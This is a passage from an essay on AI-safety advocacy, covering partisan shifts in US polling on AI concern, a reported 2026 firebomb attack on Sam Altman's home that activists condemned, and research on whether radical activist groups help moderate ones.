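One risk of campaigning is that people start to follow their party on AI. Since 2021, the Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025) notes that Republicans used to be more worried than Democrats. By June 2025 the parties were level, with 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats more concerned than excited, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*. By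 June 2026 Democrats were clearly more worried, Roser reports.

| Pew survey | More likely to be concerned |
|---|---|
| 2021 | Republicans, by about 15 points |
| 2023 | Republicans, by about 15 points |
| 2025 | Democrats, by 1 point |
| 2026 | Democrats, by 7 points |

By this measure, the gap between the parties is smaller than it was in 2021, but it has reversed and is now growing. In 2021, Pew asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and included a short definition, but it later changed the wording. The change affects comparisons of overall concern across years more than comparisons between the parties, because everyone in a given year was asked the same question.

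People divide further on more pointed questions. In September 2026, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

Campaigners are probably not the main cause. They had been active since early 2023, but the parties changed places only after that year's survey. The change of president is a likelier cause. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Republicans and Democrats had roughly the same opinion of AI companies in 2024. Trump then took office and promoted AI, and by spring 2026, 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats said their view of those companies had improved over the past year. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that Democrats have also become more sceptical than Republicans that the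 government can regulate AI effectively. This may be because they distrust the people now running the government.

Holly Elmore feared in 2023 that if Trump supported a pause in AI development, his opponents would turn against it. Instead, he backed faster development, and his opponents became more worried about AI.

Concern about AI has also spread in ways that have little to do with party. For the first time, a majority of adults under 30 (55%) are more concerned than excited, matching people in their thirties and forties, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). About half of Republicans are also still more concerned than excited. Campaigners have good reason to want to keep Republicans' support, since the moratorium might have survived if Bannon and Blackburn had seen AI regulation as a Democratic cause.

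### The attack on Altman's home

Between 3 and 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026, somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. According to Transformer, officers reportedly found a manifesto in his backpack with the names and home addresses of other AI executives. He had written online about existential risk from AI and had reportedly posted 34 messages over a couple of years on PauseAI's Discord server, a group chat that anyone could join.

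PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment", and other people in AI safety condemned it too. Many people outside the field joked about the attack or cheered it on Reddit and Instagram, some under their full names, much as others had celebrated the killing of a health insurance executive in December 2024. Within 48 hours of the attack, police also arrested two people over a shooting at Altman's house and released them while the investigation continued. The two reportedly had no connection with the first suspect.

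None of this shows that campaigning caused the attack. Posting in an open chat group doesn't mean the attacker was following its instructions, and PauseAI publicly opposed violence. Many thousands of people have read that AI could kill everyone and have not attacked anybody. Campaigning could still have had some influence, because a warning of extinction could give someone already inclined to violence a justification for it.

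Transformer argues that political organising makes violence less likely by giving angry people something useful to do. It points out that climate activists have warned of catastrophe for decades, with less violence against oil executives than one might expect if such warnings reliably radicalised people. The comparison is reassuring but rough, because climate change is gradual and has no single house or laboratory that someone could imagine burning down to stop it.

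Whatever caused the attack on Altman's home, campaigners' opponents can use it to discredit people who had nothing to do with it, and careless language makes that easier. Before the attack, CAIS had parted ways with John Sherman over his remark about burning down laboratories.

### Whether radical groups help moderate ones

Sociologists use the term "radical flank effect" for the influence of a movement's more extreme groups on its moderate ones. Elmore was counting on a positive one when she predicted that calls for a pause would make smaller demands look reasonable.

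In 2022, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg ran two online experiments with 2,772 people to test whether a movement's radical groups affect support for its moderate ones. Participants read about a moderate group in the animal rights or climate movement and a second group in the same movement, whose tactics or agenda varied in how radical they were. When the second group used radical tactics such as destroying property, people saw the moderates as less extreme and supported them more, although the description of the moderates was the same. A radical agenda didn't have this effect.

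That result gives Elmore less support than it first seems to. PauseAI makes a radical demand, but it holds legal protests and condemns violence. In the experiments, extreme tactics rather than radical demands made the moderates look better, and PauseAI rightly rejects such tactics. They can also reduce support for the radicals themselves, and the moderates cannot control how far the radicals go.

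A British study found a similar effect outside the laboratory. In November 2022 the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted London's orbital motorway for several days. Researchers including James Ozden of Social Change Lab, the organisation behind the 2026 trial of AI messages, surveyed 1,415 people before and after the disruption. Those who became more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group. The study had no control group, so people who followed the news more closely that week may have been responding to other news.

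The evidence on serious violence is less favorable to radicals. Erica Chenoweth and Kurt Schock compared mass nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of them against governments. Those with an armed group fighting alongside them were no more likely to succeed overall and tended to attract fewer participants. These campaigns were far larger than anything in AI safety, but fear of violence probably keeps people away from small movements too. For example, a parent who would bring her children to a peaceful march may stay home if she expects someone to throw a firebomb.
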